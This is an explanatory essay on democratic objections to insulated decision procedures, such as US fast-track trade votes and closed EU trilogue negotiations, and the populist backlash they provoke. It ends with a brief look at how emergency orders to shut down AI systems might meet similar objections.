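# Democratic objections to insulated decision procedures, the populist backlash against them, and AI emergency powers

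## What insulated procedures are and what is said against them

An insulated procedure is a way of making a public decision that limits who can see, change or delay the decision before it takes effect. For example, the US Congress has voted on trade agreements it could not amend, negotiators settle most European Union laws in closed meetings before the full Parliament votes, and governments in a crisis act first and answer to legislators later. People usually design these procedures because open bargaining can drag on until it is too late to decide, and because organised interests can capture it and win exceptions until little of the plan survives. Critics object to the same limits because they also shut out people who will have to live with the result.

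It helps to compare three routes from first draft to final vote, because we can see how much a procedure closes off only by setting it beside one that closes off less.

### An ordinary bill in Congress

After a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, anyone can read it, and it goes to the committee that handles its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and the chair decides which ones go further. For those bills, the committee may hold hearings, where agencies, industries and citizens' groups give their views, and then a markup, where members vote on amendments and can replace the entire text if a majority agrees. Markups are typically open to the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025).

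The right to amend a bill shrinks once it reaches the House floor. The House considers most of these bills under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting to agree. Most others come with a special rule from the Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine of the thirteen seats. That rule typically allows only a fixed list of amendments, or none. It can also change the bill's text as soon as the House adopts the rule.

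In the Senate, by contrast, members can usually propose amendments on any subject, and a simple majority cannot end debate. To end it, sixteen senators must sign a motion for cloture (a limit on further debate), and two session days later three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 members, must vote for it. Up to 30 more hours of consideration follow. Both chambers must then pass identical text. The President can veto it, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

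A committee chair, the House leadership, 41 senators, a majority in either chamber or (nearly always) the President can stop an ordinary bill. Ordinary lawmaking is only partly open bargaining, because a House member without a seat on the right committee often cannot amend the bill either. The ordinary route still has a committee stage that the public can watch, and it lets a Senate minority hold out for changes.

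### A trade agreement under fast track

Fast track, officially trade promotion authority or TPA, is a US procedure under which Congress votes on a trade agreement by a deadline and without amendment. Congress created it in 1974. By then, trade talks had moved beyond tariffs to matters such as safety certification and government purchasing, where agreements required changes in US law. Congress did not want to let the President make these changes alone, but amendments in Congress could undo years of negotiation.

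The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2019) describes the steps under the most recent version of the law, passed in 2015. The President notifies Congress 90 days before opening negotiations. The US Trade Representative, who runs the negotiations, publishes a summary of the objectives and then classifies the draft texts. Any member of Congress and appropriate staff may read the drafts. Standing committees drawn from industry, labour and state and local government advise the negotiators. The public can read summaries and attend events but cannot see the text until 60 days before the President signs, when the Trade Representative must release it.

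After the agreement is signed, the House Ways and Means Committee and the Senate Finance Committee usually hold a "mock markup", in which they review a draft of the implementing bill (the law that would put the agreement into effect) and vote on changes. This works like a real markup, except that the President may ignore the result. The bill he later submits often follows the committees' version.

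Once he submits it, the committees have 45 session days to report the bill, which they cannot amend. When they report it or their time runs out, any member can call it up. Each chamber debates for at most 20 hours and then votes to accept or reject the whole package. A simple majority suffices, and senators cannot filibuster (prolong debate to prevent a vote).

Congress kept some ways to turn off the procedure. A bill loses its protection if both chambers pass a "procedural disapproval resolution" within 60 days of each other, but the resolution reaches the floor only if the same two committees report it. Since 2015, either chamber can also remove a bill's fast-track protection in that chamber if the President has failed to consult, though this would probably take 60 votes in the Senate. Either chamber can also override the procedure at any time by changing its own rules. The Congressional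 Research Service's *Implementing Bills for Trade Agreements* notes that the chambers have usually adjusted the statutory terms for each bill and kept the ban on amendments.

There are two reasons for that ban. First, an amended bill would put into effect something other than what the foreign government had agreed to. Second, if the House and Senate could pass different versions, nothing could compel them to settle on one, and no deadline would hold. According to the same study, early notice, consultation and the mock markup may give Congress control comparable in many respects to what it has over other laws. That may be true of Congress as a body, but it is less convincing for individual members, because two committees hold most of the control. A yes-or-no vote on a trade bill also decides more than a vote under most other American fast-track procedures. Those procedures mostly concern short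 resolutions approving or rejecting a single presidential action, whereas a trade bill can contain extensive policy of its own.

Open bargaining over trade did not return when the 2015 fast-track authority expired in 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) lists a minerals agreement with Japan in 2023 and deals with the United Kingdom and the European Union in 2025, all concluded without advance approval by Congress. Fast track gives legislators a larger role than they had in those agreements.

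### A European law settled in trilogue

In most areas of EU law, the European Commission, the Union's executive, proposes a text. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, in which ministers represent the national governments, must then agree on identical wording. The treaties provide for up to three readings but do not mention the trilogue, a closed meeting in which negotiators for the Parliament, Council and Commission settle the text. Trilogues developed informally in the 1990s, and *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing by the Parliament's research service, traces how the Parliament gradually introduced rules for them.

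A parliamentary committee starts by adopting a report, normally in public, and voting to open negotiations based on it. The full Parliament is then told of the decision, and a tenth of its members can demand a vote on the negotiating mandate. Of the 187 committee mandates adopted for first-reading talks between 2019 and 2024, opponents challenged 20 and defeated none.

The negotiations then take place in private. The rapporteur, the member in charge of the file, leads the Parliament's team, with the committee chair or a vice-chair presiding and "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups taking part. Staff of the three institutions work through technical points in parallel meetings. Everyone works from a four-column document, with one column for each institution's position and a fourth for the current compromise. The negotiators write the law in the fourth column, which the institutions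 do not routinely publish while talks continue. ClientEarth's *Transparency of the EU legislative process* (2025), a briefing from an environmental law organisation, objects that the public can see only the opening positions and the final outcome.

Outsiders have some recourse. The General Court of the European Union's *The European Parliament must in principle grant access, on specific request* (2018) announced a ruling that trilogues are a decisive stage of lawmaking and that their documents fall under the ordinary right of access. But a citizen has to request the documents, and an answer that arrives after the deal comes too late to influence it. Members of Parliament outside the negotiating team depend on the negotiators, who must report back to the committee after each meeting. Del Monte cites 2019 research that found they did not always do so and that some reports lacked substance.

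A provisional deal goes to the committee for a single vote and then to the full Parliament, while the Council approves it separately. Members of Parliament can still propose amendments, but any that passed would send the text back for renegotiation with the Council, so most deals go through largely unaltered. Either institution can still reject the law. Trilogues are routine. In the 2019–2024 term, 297 of 415 files went through them, over a total of 973 meetings.

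| | Ordinary US bill | Trade agreement under fast track | EU law settled in trilogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the text | The public, from introduction | Members of Congress and some staff during talks; the public 60 days before signature | The public at the start and end; negotiators in between, others on request |
| Who can change it | Committee members and senators; House members if the special rule allows | The negotiators; two committees can advise | The negotiators; the full Parliament, at the price of reopening the deal |
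| Who can stop it | Committee chair, House leaders, 41 senators, either chamber, the President | The President, or a majority in either chamber | Parliament or Council |

### Three objections

Critics bring three complaints against procedures of this kind.

1. Secrecy before the decision. People learn the terms too late to influence them, and cannot tell which of their representatives gave what away.
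2. Lost rights of amendment. A legislator who likes most of a package and detests one chapter must swallow the chapter or reject everything.
3. Rule by experts whom voters cannot remove. Unelected officials make choices that create winners and losers, and no election can replace them.

The complaint about experts fits the two insulated routes above only loosely, because elected politicians vote at the end, even though appointed negotiators and technical staff write much of the text. It applies fully to a non-majoritarian institution, meaning a public body such as a central bank or a court that holds power although voters neither elect nor directly remove its members. Critics of the EU often combine all three complaints into the charge of a democratic deficit, which means that a body's power over people exceeds their means of contesting and changing what it does. Scholars dispute whether the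 EU has one. Follesdal and Hix (2005), in *Why There is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, argue that it does, because even the thinnest theory of democracy requires a contest over leadership and the direction of policy. They call government without that contest an enlightened form of authoritarianism. Evidence that the EU produces good results would not rebut this argument, since an enlightened authoritarian may produce them too.

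A procedure can be open to one of the three complaints but not another. A House bill under suspension of the rules is public from the day it is introduced, but no member can amend it on the floor. Elected politicians lead the Parliament's side of a trilogue, but the bargaining is secret. A constitutional court may hear argument in public and publish its reasons even though voters cannot remove its judges. So a remedy for one complaint may not address the others. Publishing every draft of a trade agreement would leave the ban on amendments in place, and restoring amendments would not make a central banker removable.

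### Legitimacy, populism and wedge issues

Defenders and critics often misunderstand each other because they have different sources of acceptance in mind. *Input legitimacy* is acceptance based on how people took part in a decision, as when residents put up with a new local tax because they voted on it. *Output legitimacy* is acceptance based on results, as when the same residents trust an unelected water board because the water is clean. Insulated procedures mostly give up some input legitimacy in the hope of gaining output legitimacy. This fails when the results disappoint, because people who had no part in a decision then have little reason to accept it.

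*Populism* is politics that sets a wronged people against a self-serving elite and claims sole authority to speak for the people. A candidate makes a populist argument if he says that bankers wrote a treaty in secret and that everyone who opposes his campaign is on their side, but not if he only asks to see the treaty's text.

A *wedge issue* is one that divides an opposing coalition and that someone raises in order to split it. If a party depends on both export farmers and steelworkers, its rivals can force a vote on steel tariffs to make the two groups quarrel. The rivals may also have sincere views about tariffs. Here, a *divider* is an actor who gains by setting a coalition's members against one another, whatever the actor thinks of the issue. One example is a foreign government that runs some online accounts praising a law and others denouncing it.

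These terms matter for a newer kind of decision, the *AI emergency measure*, which is an order or law that restricts, suspends or shuts down an artificial intelligence system faster than ordinary lawmaking or rulemaking would allow. An example would be an order requiring a company to take a model offline within hours.

### Where the positions part

Part of the disagreement is about democratic principle. Critics hold that secrecy, packages that cannot be amended and experts who cannot be removed deprive citizens of something that good policy cannot make up for. Defenders reply that elected legislatures chose these procedures and can revoke them, and that some decisions turn out better when nobody can reopen them. Both positions appeared in the 2015 fight in Congress over the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve Pacific countries.

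A second disagreement, which evidence could in principle settle, is whether people turned to populist parties because of how governments made decisions or because of what those decisions did to their jobs and towns. Politicians tend to assume an answer. The Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden Introduces Bill to Reassert Congressional Authority Over International Trade* (2026), a press release for a Democratic senator's bill, says that decades of executive overreach "fueled public dissatisfaction with trade actions". It offers no evidence for that, and the higher consumer costs and harm to workers it also cites would explain the dissatisfaction just as well. If people turned to populist parties mainly because of the results, opening up the procedure will win back few voters.

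Whether AI emergency measures would provoke the same reaction depends partly on that answer. Trade agreements produced visible losers over years, whereas a shutdown order might last a week, or might cut off a tool that millions of people use at work. A divider could also exploit a disagreement that trade negotiators seldom had to worry about, since people who agree that an AI system is dangerous can still disagree bitterly about who should have the power to switch it off.

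The remaining dispute is over safeguards. Legislatures can require published reasons, expiry dates, court review or a later vote, and each restores some of the oversight that the procedure removed. But each may also reduce the speed or secrecy that the procedure was designed to provide, and some come too late to help. For example, if an order lapses after thirty days unless legislators renew it, officials can still act without legislative approval for those thirty days.

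## The case against fast-track trade votes

The twelve countries negotiating the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) made up about 40 percent of the world economy and included the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia and Vietnam. By early 2015 the text was almost complete, but the previous fast-track law had expired in 2007. New Zealand's trade minister warned on a visit to Washington that the talks could not close until Congress passed a new one. Because President Obama needed the fast-track law before he could complete the agreement, Congress debated both that spring.

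Most opponents were Democrats resisting a president of their own party. They complained that he was asking them to give up the right to amend a text they could barely study and their voters could not see.

### Reading the draft

A member of Congress who wanted to read the draft had to go to a soundproof room in the basement of the Capitol. NPR's *A Trade Deal Read In Secret By Only A Few* (2015) set out the rules. Members handed over their phones and other devices. They could take notes, but the notes had to stay in the room. An aide could come in only with a high-level security clearance. Members could not ask an outside lawyer or industry expert to go through the wording, and they could not tell the public what they had read. The room had no computer for looking up an unfamiliar term. (NPR first reported that a trade official watched over each reading, then corrected this: the US Trade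 Representative's office said it now sent someone only when a senator asked.)

Senator Barbara Boxer of California described her own visit in the Congressional Record's *The Middle Class* (2015). A guard took her electronics and told her he would keep her notes in a file. She refused to take notes on those terms because someone else could then read them.

The clearance rule hindered Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia more than the guard did. His trade specialist had no clearance, so Manchin read highly technical chapters without him and could not discuss them with him afterwards. Representative Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut found that the text was only "confidential", a lower classification than secret or top secret, and accused the administration of imposing stricter rules on members than the document required.

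The ban on discussing the text also weakened the critics in public debate. Obama complained that they kept attacking an agreement from 25 years earlier instead of telling him what was wrong with this one. Michael Wessel, an adviser with clearance to read the drafts, answered in a column excerpted in Common Dreams' *I've Read Obama's Secret Trade Deal* (2015). He had already given the government specific criticisms, but the law forbade him to repeat them in public, and the president could then fault him for being vague. A group of House Democrats also said, in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Lynch, that they had read the draft and found serious problems but could not tell their constituents what these were.

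### The private advisers

Wessel and the other members of the 28 advisory committees could see US proposals that the public could not. According to The Intercept (2015), the 16 industry committees had the most access, and their members included AT&T, General Electric, Apple, Dow Chemical, Nike and Walmart. The intellectual property committee included the recording and pharmaceutical industries' associations but no digital-rights group such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation. In a 2014 Washington Post count, 306 of the 566 advisers came from private companies and 174 from trade associations, together 85 percent.

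The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) replied that it had enlarged the committees to include unions, environmental and consumer groups, and others. According to its *Open Government Plan* (2016), all of them could review US proposals before negotiators presented them to other governments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Voice of Business* points out that business and agriculture hold only a small minority of the 14 seats on the most senior committee. That is a fair point about one committee, but the critics were counting all the committees, and the overall balance hardly changed. Business still supplied 84 percent of the advisers in 2023, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Business Interests Dominate U.S. Trade Advisory System* (2023).

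Industry advisers were also bound by non-disclosure agreements, but secrecy hurts a company less than a campaign group. A drug company can win longer patents by arguing for them in a closed committee, whereas a consumer group's main source of influence is telling the public what is going on. Many civil society groups refused to join the public-interest committee that the Trade Representative's office proposed in 2014 for this reason.

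### The concessions of March 2015

On 18 March 2015 the Trade Representative, Michael Froman, offered House Democrats easier access to the text of the Pacific trade pact. According to Reuters' *U.S. seeks to ease Congress concerns of secrecy in Pacific trade pact* (2015), members could read the full text when it suited them, without administration officials present, and could bring one aide from their own office with a security clearance. They would also get plain-English summaries of each chapter.

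Congressional access to the negotiating text had improved. Sander Levin of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the House Ways and Means Committee, recalled in the Congressional Record (2015) that only a couple of years earlier the U.S. Trade Representative's office had refused to show any member the bracketed text, the working draft in which brackets mark each country's position on unsettled wording. Until much more recently, it had also refused to let members' personal aides see the text, even those with top-secret clearance. Levin credited pressure from Congress for both changes but still called the remaining limits "unreasonable and burdensome".

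Needham and Cirilli (2015) reported in *Democratic critics rebuff latest White House trade overture* that a group of other Democrats renewed their vow to block the president's trade agenda on the day of the offer. Froman had made it easier for members to read the text, but they still could not take their notes away, consult an expert without clearance or tell voters what they had found. Boxer and Manchin complained in May, so they were describing the rules after he had relaxed them. According to press accounts from that month, members received the text one section at a time, which is hard to reconcile with his promise of the full text.

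A bill by Manchin and Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts would have required the president to publish the draft's bracketed text at least 60 days before Congress voted on fast track. In a debate printed in the Congressional Record as *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 1381* (2015), Warren answered the reasons she had heard for secrecy. She said that if the deal was unfinished, the government could publish the finished parts, and that publication could not reveal the American position to the other governments because they had already seen it. The remaining reason, which she said she had heard several times, was that the public would oppose the deal if it knew the details. She replied that this "is how our democracy is supposed to work".

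Her second answer is weaker than it looks, because negotiators also keep drafts secret from their own industries and voters, who might attack a tentative concession before anyone knows what the country will get in return. Both senators also relied on the precedent of President George W. Bush, who in 2001 published the draft of a Free Trade Area of the Americas, with the positions of 34 countries, months before Congress gave him fast track. The precedent shows that a president can publish a draft and still win the vote, but not whether a published draft can survive the last round of bargaining, because the 34 countries never concluded the agreement.

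Orrin Hatch, the Utah Republican who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, blocked the bill. He compared the talks to selling a house, saying no sensible owner would post every offer online, and noted that the fast-track bill itself required the agreement's text to be published 60 days before signature. Warren had already objected that by then Congress would no longer be able to act on anything the public told it.

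### What the right to amend is worth

An example shows what the critics thought they were losing. Suppose a chamber of 100 members considers a trade deal with one disputed clause. Sixty members value the clause at −1 and the rest of the deal at +3. The other 40 like both.

If the chamber can amend the deal, one of the 60 moves to strike the clause, and the motion carries 60 to 40. Under an up-or-down vote, nobody can make that motion. Each of the 60 must choose between the whole package, worth 3 − 1 = +2, and no deal, worth 0, so all 60 vote yes. The other 40 also vote yes, and the deal passes 100 to 0 with the clause that 60 members wanted to remove.

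The clause could have been a good deal worse. The 60 would still vote yes if it cost them 2, or 2.9, so whoever writes the package can add unwanted provisions until a majority barely prefers the deal to nothing. The 60 might threaten to reject everything unless the negotiators drop the clause. But negotiators have little reason to believe them, because each would lose 2 by carrying out the threat. (The example assumes that the other countries would still sign without the clause. Defenders of fast track doubt exactly that, and argue that partners hold back their final offers if Congress can amend.)

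Manchin told Hatch that if he found something in the finished agreement that would harm Utah, he could not change it, and 51 votes would pass the agreement anyway. Hatch answered that he could fight the agreement on the Senate floor, and that the administration knew it had to bring back something both parties could accept. Those safeguards protect against a clause bad enough to sink the deal, but not against one that is merely unwelcome.

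Boxer recalled voting for fast track in 1988 so that the government could negotiate what became the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) with Canada and Mexico. Five years later she thought the resulting agreement was a bad deal, but she could not amend it and could only vote against it.

### Why secrecy and the amendment ban are worse together

Secret negotiations and the ban on amendments would each have been easier to accept without the other. If the public can read drafts during the talks, people can press negotiators for changes even though Congress cannot amend the agreement later. Secrecy does less harm if Congress can still fix mistakes by amending the final text.

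In *Trade Promotion Authority, the Trans Pacific Partnership, and Secrecy*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Levine argued that secrecy and fast track together deny small businesses, unions and the public any chance to affect a trade agreement's terms. Only officials and a few industries can influence the text while negotiators are writing it. Nobody can change it once it is published, so everyone else can only oppose the whole agreement. Levine conceded that Congress would have struggled to reopen a twelve-country deal even without fast track, but he thought fast track reduced a slim chance to almost none.

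Supporters of the TPP might have worried more that secrecy would turn objections to one chapter into opposition to the whole agreement. Someone who can reach the negotiators will ask for changes to that chapter, but someone who hears about it only when the text is final has to campaign for rejection, alongside people who hate the entire deal. Levine warned that secrecy could bring down the TPP, as he said it had brought down the earlier Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement.

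The order of events matched his description. Congress gave up its right to amend the agreement in June 2015, the negotiators finished in October, and the public got all 30 chapters on 5 November (Northam, 2015, *Obama Lifts Veil Of Secrecy On TPP*).

### The "Right Track" alternative

House Democrats led by Levin offered their own bill, which is summarised in the Ways and Means Committee Democratic Staff's *Right Track for TPP Act of 2015* (2015). It applied only to the TPP and kept the up-or-down vote, but the president had to meet conditions to get one.

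Under Right Track, Congress would first give negotiators specific instructions on twelve subjects. For example, the TPP would have to contain enforceable rules against currency manipulation (holding down a currency to make exports cheaper), and countries such as Vietnam and Mexico would have to bring their labour laws up to international standards before Congress voted. The agreement would get a fast-track vote only after bipartisan groups of House and Senate members decided that the negotiators had followed the instructions. The fast-track bill, by contrast, set general objectives and left the president to judge whether he had made progress towards them.

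Aides with clearances could read every proposal and the combined text, which was marked to show which country supported what, even when their member wasn't in the room. Congress could also withdraw fast track in two ways. Either of the responsible committees could vote to remove it after the president gave notice that he meant to conclude the deal, or a third of the members of both chambers could sponsor a resolution to remove it. Each chamber then had to vote on the resolution, and fast track would end if both passed it.

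In the 100-member example, this lets the 60 tell negotiators in advance to leave the clause out, and lets them enforce the order without rejecting a deal they like. But the public would still not have seen the draft, and a few selected members would have decided whether the president had complied. Some instructions may also have asked for more than any partner would sign. One would have kept US car tariffs in place until Japan opened its own market or, failing that, for 30 years.

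The critics who sponsored Right Track were willing to vote without amendments on an agreement that met their demands on wages, medicines and currency. Many of them objected strongly to the amendment ban mainly because they expected a bad agreement. Paul Ryan, the Republican who chaired Ways and Means, refused to let the committee vote on Right Track.

### The votes, and who voted no

The Senate blocked debate on fast track on 12 May, when supporters fell eight votes short of the 60 they needed. Its leaders reached a deal the next day, and the Senate passed the bill on 22 May by 62 to 37.

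The Senate bill joined fast track to aid for workers who lose their jobs to imports. House leaders held a separate vote on each part, and both had to pass for the bill to pass. On 12 June most Democrats voted against the aid, which they normally supported, because defeating it would also stop fast track. The aid failed by 126 to 302, so the bill did not pass, even though the House voted 219 to 211 for fast track. By then 281 members of Congress had voted for fast track, but outsiders could not find out how many of them had read the draft. When The Intercept asked the two security offices in charge of the reading rooms, neither would say whether it kept a log of visitors.

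House leaders brought fast track back without the aid, attached to a bill about retirement accounts for federal law-enforcement officers and firefighters. These are the official tallies for June:

| Date | Chamber | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | House | Aid for displaced workers | 126 | 302 |
| 12 June | House | Fast track | 219 | 211 |
| 18 June | House | Fast track on its own | 218 | 208 |
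| 23 June | Senate | Ending debate (60 needed) | 60 | 37 |
| 24 June | Senate | Final passage | 60 | 38 |

Obama signed the law on 29 June. *Fast Track*, a campaign page by the consumer group Public Citizen, says the law passed by one vote thanks to "procedural gimmicks". The one-vote margin describes only the Senate vote to end debate, which received exactly the number of votes it needed.

On 18 June, 158 Democrats and 50 Republicans voted no, for largely different reasons. The Democrats talked mostly about work and corporate power. In the Congressional Record's *Fast-Tracking the Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2015), DeLauro said that Americans would have to compete with Vietnamese workers earning 56 cents an hour, that drug prices would rise, and that Walmart and Halliburton had a say when workers had none. Many on the left also objected to investor-state dispute settlement, which lets a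 foreign company take a government to an international tribunal over rules that hurt its investment.

Some Republicans favoured trade but did not want to give more authority to Obama, whom they already accused of governing without Congress. Others, most prominently Senator Jeff Sessions of Alabama, feared that the TPP would open new routes for foreign workers and that its governing commission could later change the terms without a vote in Congress.

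The two sides could not have written a trade agreement together. The left wanted stricter international rules on labour and the environment, while Sessions and his allies thought such rules already bound the country too tightly. They agreed on currency manipulation and, above all, on procedure. Both held that because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, members should not sign that power away for a text the public had never seen. Objecting to procedure suited the coalition because its members did not have to say what the agreement should contain.

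### From the 2016 election to the end of fast track

Insurgent candidates in both parties, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, attacked the TPP throughout their campaigns for the 2016 presidential nominations. Hillary Clinton, who had praised the agreement as Secretary of State, came out against it in October 2015, so both eventual nominees opposed it. Obama never submitted the implementing bill. Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017, in his first week in office, and the other eleven countries went ahead with a revised version.

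Public Citizen says anger over fast track helped keep the TPP from ever having a majority in Congress. That may be partly right, but the group campaigned against both fast track and the TPP. Opponents who were angry about the procedure were also usually angry about factory jobs, so it is impossible to tell from the 2016 result how much each motive mattered.

The law outlasted the agreement that prompted it. In January 2020 Congress used it to approve the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, the replacement for NAFTA, by large majorities in both parties. House Democrats, who had won control of the chamber in 2018, held out until the administration went back to Mexico and Canada for stronger labour enforcement and weaker protection for drug makers. This counts against the critics' argument, because it shows that a majority with a leader willing to wait can get a clause changed despite the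 ban on amendments, although 60 members acting separately probably could not.

Fast track lapsed in 2021. Some House Republicans tried to revive it with a bill described in White & Case's *House Republicans Introduce Bill to Renew 2015 Trade Promotion Authority Law*, but presidents have mostly gone without it, instead making agreements that scholars call "mini-deals". The Congressional Research Service notes that the legal basis for these deals is often unclear.

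### Where the power went

In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on nearly every trading partner by declaring national emergencies. By law, Congress can vote to end such an emergency, but House Republican leaders found a way to avoid the vote. A resolution passed in March 2025 kept the remaining days of that year's session from counting toward the deadline for a vote on the first of these emergencies. In September the House voted 213 to 211 to do the same for a later emergency until the end of March 2026, according to Reason's *House Republicans Just Voted To Give Even More Tariff Power Away* (2025).

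That autumn the Senate passed a resolution against the global tariffs by 51 to 47. Diaz, in *Senate snubs Trump on trade in third anti-tariff vote this week*, called it largely symbolic because House leaders refused to take it up. Under fast track, those 51 senators could have defeated a trade agreement by voting no. A majority in either chamber can block a president who needs Congress's approval. If he already holds the power, both chambers have to pass a law to stop him, and he can veto it, so opponents in practice need two-thirds of each.

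In February 2026 three House Republicans helped Democrats defeat another attempt to prevent such votes, and six then voted to end the tariffs on Canada. On 20 February the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the emergency law did not authorise tariffs, because the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. Trump then imposed a general tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which limits such tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them. Congress did not extend it, and the tariff ended on 24 July. The Rio Times' *Can a Democratic Congress Limit Trump's Tariffs* (2026) reports that the administration imposed duties of 10 or 12.5 percent on 60 economies that same day under Section 301, which targets unfair foreign practices and requires no vote in Congress.

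Trump would have these powers even if the critics had lost and fast track were still in force, because Congress delegated them decades earlier. But opponents of fast track said they wanted to return trade policy to Congress, and very little of it has gone back. The end of fast track removed the main procedure for bringing a president's trade agreements to a vote in Congress and left in place the laws that let him act alone. The courts have since limited Trump more than Congress has. By the critics' own standards, the present arrangement is worse than the one they fought in 2015, since Congress has no right to amend a tariff proclamation and often gets no binding vote on one.

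Some of the people who wrote the 2015 law now want to take power back. Ron Wyden, the Democrat who sponsored that law with Hatch and Ryan, is one of 28 co-sponsors of a Senate bill to repeal Section 122 and another old tariff statute, as DNA India's *'No Majority, No Problem'* reports. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but according to Legal 500's *Post-Election Trade Outlook* (2026), they probably can't get the majorities needed to override a veto.

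## The case against closed decision-making in the European Union

Americans who disliked fast track knew which president had asked for it and which members of Congress had voted for it, and could try to vote them out. A European who dislikes an EU law can help replace her national government and her member of the European Parliament, but neither election decides who runs the Union or what it does next.

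Follesdal and Hix argued from that gap that the Union has a democratic deficit. They were answering the scholars Giandomenico Majone and Andrew Moravcsik, who held that the Union was already about as democratic as it could or should be.

### Why good policy is not enough

The two critics conceded a good deal. EU laws need large majorities in several institutions, so policy might well end up close to what voters in the political centre want. They thought the left had argued poorly for its claim that EU policy leans systematically to the right, and that the claim was quite possibly wrong. They were also happy to keep party politics out of courts and food-safety agencies. Their own argument has five steps:

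1. A government is not legitimate merely because its policies happen to suit people today. People also need some mechanism that keeps policy in line with what they want. The subjects of a benevolent ruler have no such mechanism, and his successor may be much less benevolent.
2. What people want is not fixed in advance. Voters work out what they think about a complicated policy partly by hearing rival parties argue about it.
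3. Parties take the trouble to devise alternatives and explain them because they hope to win power. If nobody can win power that way, voters hear fewer alternatives.
4. The EU has no contest of this kind. National elections turn on domestic issues, and parties treat European Parliament elections as a mid-term verdict on the national government. In neither do voters choose between rival leaders for the Union or rival programmes for it.
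5. So even if EU policy matches current opinion, nobody can show that it matches the opinion people would hold after a proper argument.

Labour law was one of their examples. Nearly everyone seemed to agree that Europe's economies needed structural reform. The Commission could have proposed common rules on hiring and firing in small and medium-sized firms, but that would have been highly controversial in most member states. Instead, governments used informal coordination to encourage one another to reform, and parties at home had no reason to carry out the reforms. In a national system, one party would have campaigned for the change and another against it, and the winner could have claimed a mandate.

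Moravcsik's answer was that voters care little about what the EU regulates, so a political contest over it would not overcome their apathy. But people seldom take an interest in an issue before politicians start fighting over it, so apathy under the present system is poor evidence that a contest would fail to interest voters.

The fifth step is hard for critics to use, because if nobody knows what voters would want after a debate that never took place, the critics do not know that EU policy would have come out differently. Follesdal and Hix think it almost certainly would have, though they admit that debate can change people's minds for the worse. The burden of proof still falls on officials, who should be able to show that the people they hold power over have had a chance to consider the alternatives and reject them. In 2006, EU officials could not show this.

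In 2006 the Parliament could only delay most EU laws, but the Lisbon Treaty of 2009 gave it an equal say with the Council on most of them. The paper also suggested that parties should back rival candidates for Commission president before a European election. The main parties did so in 2014, and Jean-Claude Juncker, the candidate of the group that won the most seats, got the job. In 2019 national leaders passed over all the declared candidates and chose Ursula von der Leyen, who had not stood. She stood in 2024 and kept the post.

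That is a contest of sorts, but it has not produced a government and an opposition. Each national government nominates a commissioner, usually from its own political camp, so the Commission includes members of parties that lost the European election as well as members of those that won.

### Critics with nowhere else to go

In *Political Opposition and the European Union* (2007), the Irish political scientist Peter Mair asked what happens to critics in a system like this. He used an old distinction between opposing a government's policies while accepting its right to govern and rejecting the whole system of government. If people have no outlet for the first kind of opposition, he argued, they either give up or turn against the system.

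Europeans can vote and have representatives, but they cannot organise an opposition that campaigns against a European government. So critics of the EU's policies are "almost forced to organize opposition to the EU". A postal worker who objects to an EU law that opened her industry to competition will find no party that can promise to take office in Brussels and repeal it, but she may well find one at home that promises to leave the Union. Follesdal and Hix had noticed the same thing, and compared anti-EU parties to the Anti-Federalists, who opposed the US constitution itself rather than any policy made under it.

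Mair put much of the blame on the mainstream parties. National governments and parliaments decide how far integration goes, so national elections are the place to argue about it. European elections are the natural place to argue about issues like working conditions and pollution, because the European Parliament helps to write those laws. Yet parties mostly talk about the shape of the Union at European elections, which cannot change it, and keep quiet about it at national ones. Even two Danish anti-EU movements that won almost a quarter of the vote in the 1999 European election chose not to contest national elections.

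He thought that national elections also came to matter less as national governments handed over more decisions to Brussels. Parties could no longer promise policies that EU rules forbade, and they found it difficult to campaign against a central bank or an expert agency. He expected voters to direct some of the resulting frustration at national politicians, and thought this was one reason populism had grown so easily in European countries.

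His main evidence was the defeat of the proposed European constitution in 2005. Only 45 percent of French voters and fewer than 40 percent of Dutch voters supported it. Even in Luxembourg, which is home to several EU institutions, support reached just 57 percent. He acknowledged that voters were also worried about enlargement and about price rises they blamed on the euro, neither of which was on the ballot. The Dutch had never held a national referendum in modern times, and they used this one to air old complaints. That fits his theory quite well, since people who get one chance in decades to object are likely to raise all their complaints at once.

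It doesn't show how much hostility to the EU comes from the lack of an opposition, though, because he did not compare countries where the mainstream parties argued about Europe with countries where they kept quiet. His explanation also implies that if party leaders keep Europe out of national elections because the silence suits them, reformers will not start the argument just by opening up meetings in Brussels.

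### Deals at first reading

Most of the arguing over an EU law ends in a trilogue, and the negotiators usually finish before the full Parliament has taken a formal position. The Parliament then adopts the agreed text as its first-reading position, and the Council makes it law by accepting it unchanged.

The Parliament and the Council can still hold two later readings but now rarely do. According to the Parliament's activity reports, they agreed 29 percent of laws at first reading in the 1999–2004 term and 89 percent in 2014–2019. No law went to a third reading in the later term. The rules encourage agreement at first reading, which has no deadline and lets the Parliament amend by a simple majority of those voting. At second reading, the Parliament has three or four months and needs a majority of all its members to amend.

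The full Parliament seldom reopens a provisional deal, partly because the larger political groups have usually taken part in the negotiations. Their negotiators ask colleagues to preserve the concessions they won.

The final vote is public, so citizens can see who supported the finished law, but it is much harder for them to find out who gave up what to reach agreement. Suppose a party campaigns for a ban on a chemical, and the law that emerges only requires a warning label. Unless its voters know whether the party fought for the ban and lost or traded it away for something else, they cannot sensibly reward or punish it. Follesdal and Hix asked for this kind of information about the Council: who proposed what, which amendments failed and who was on the losing side.

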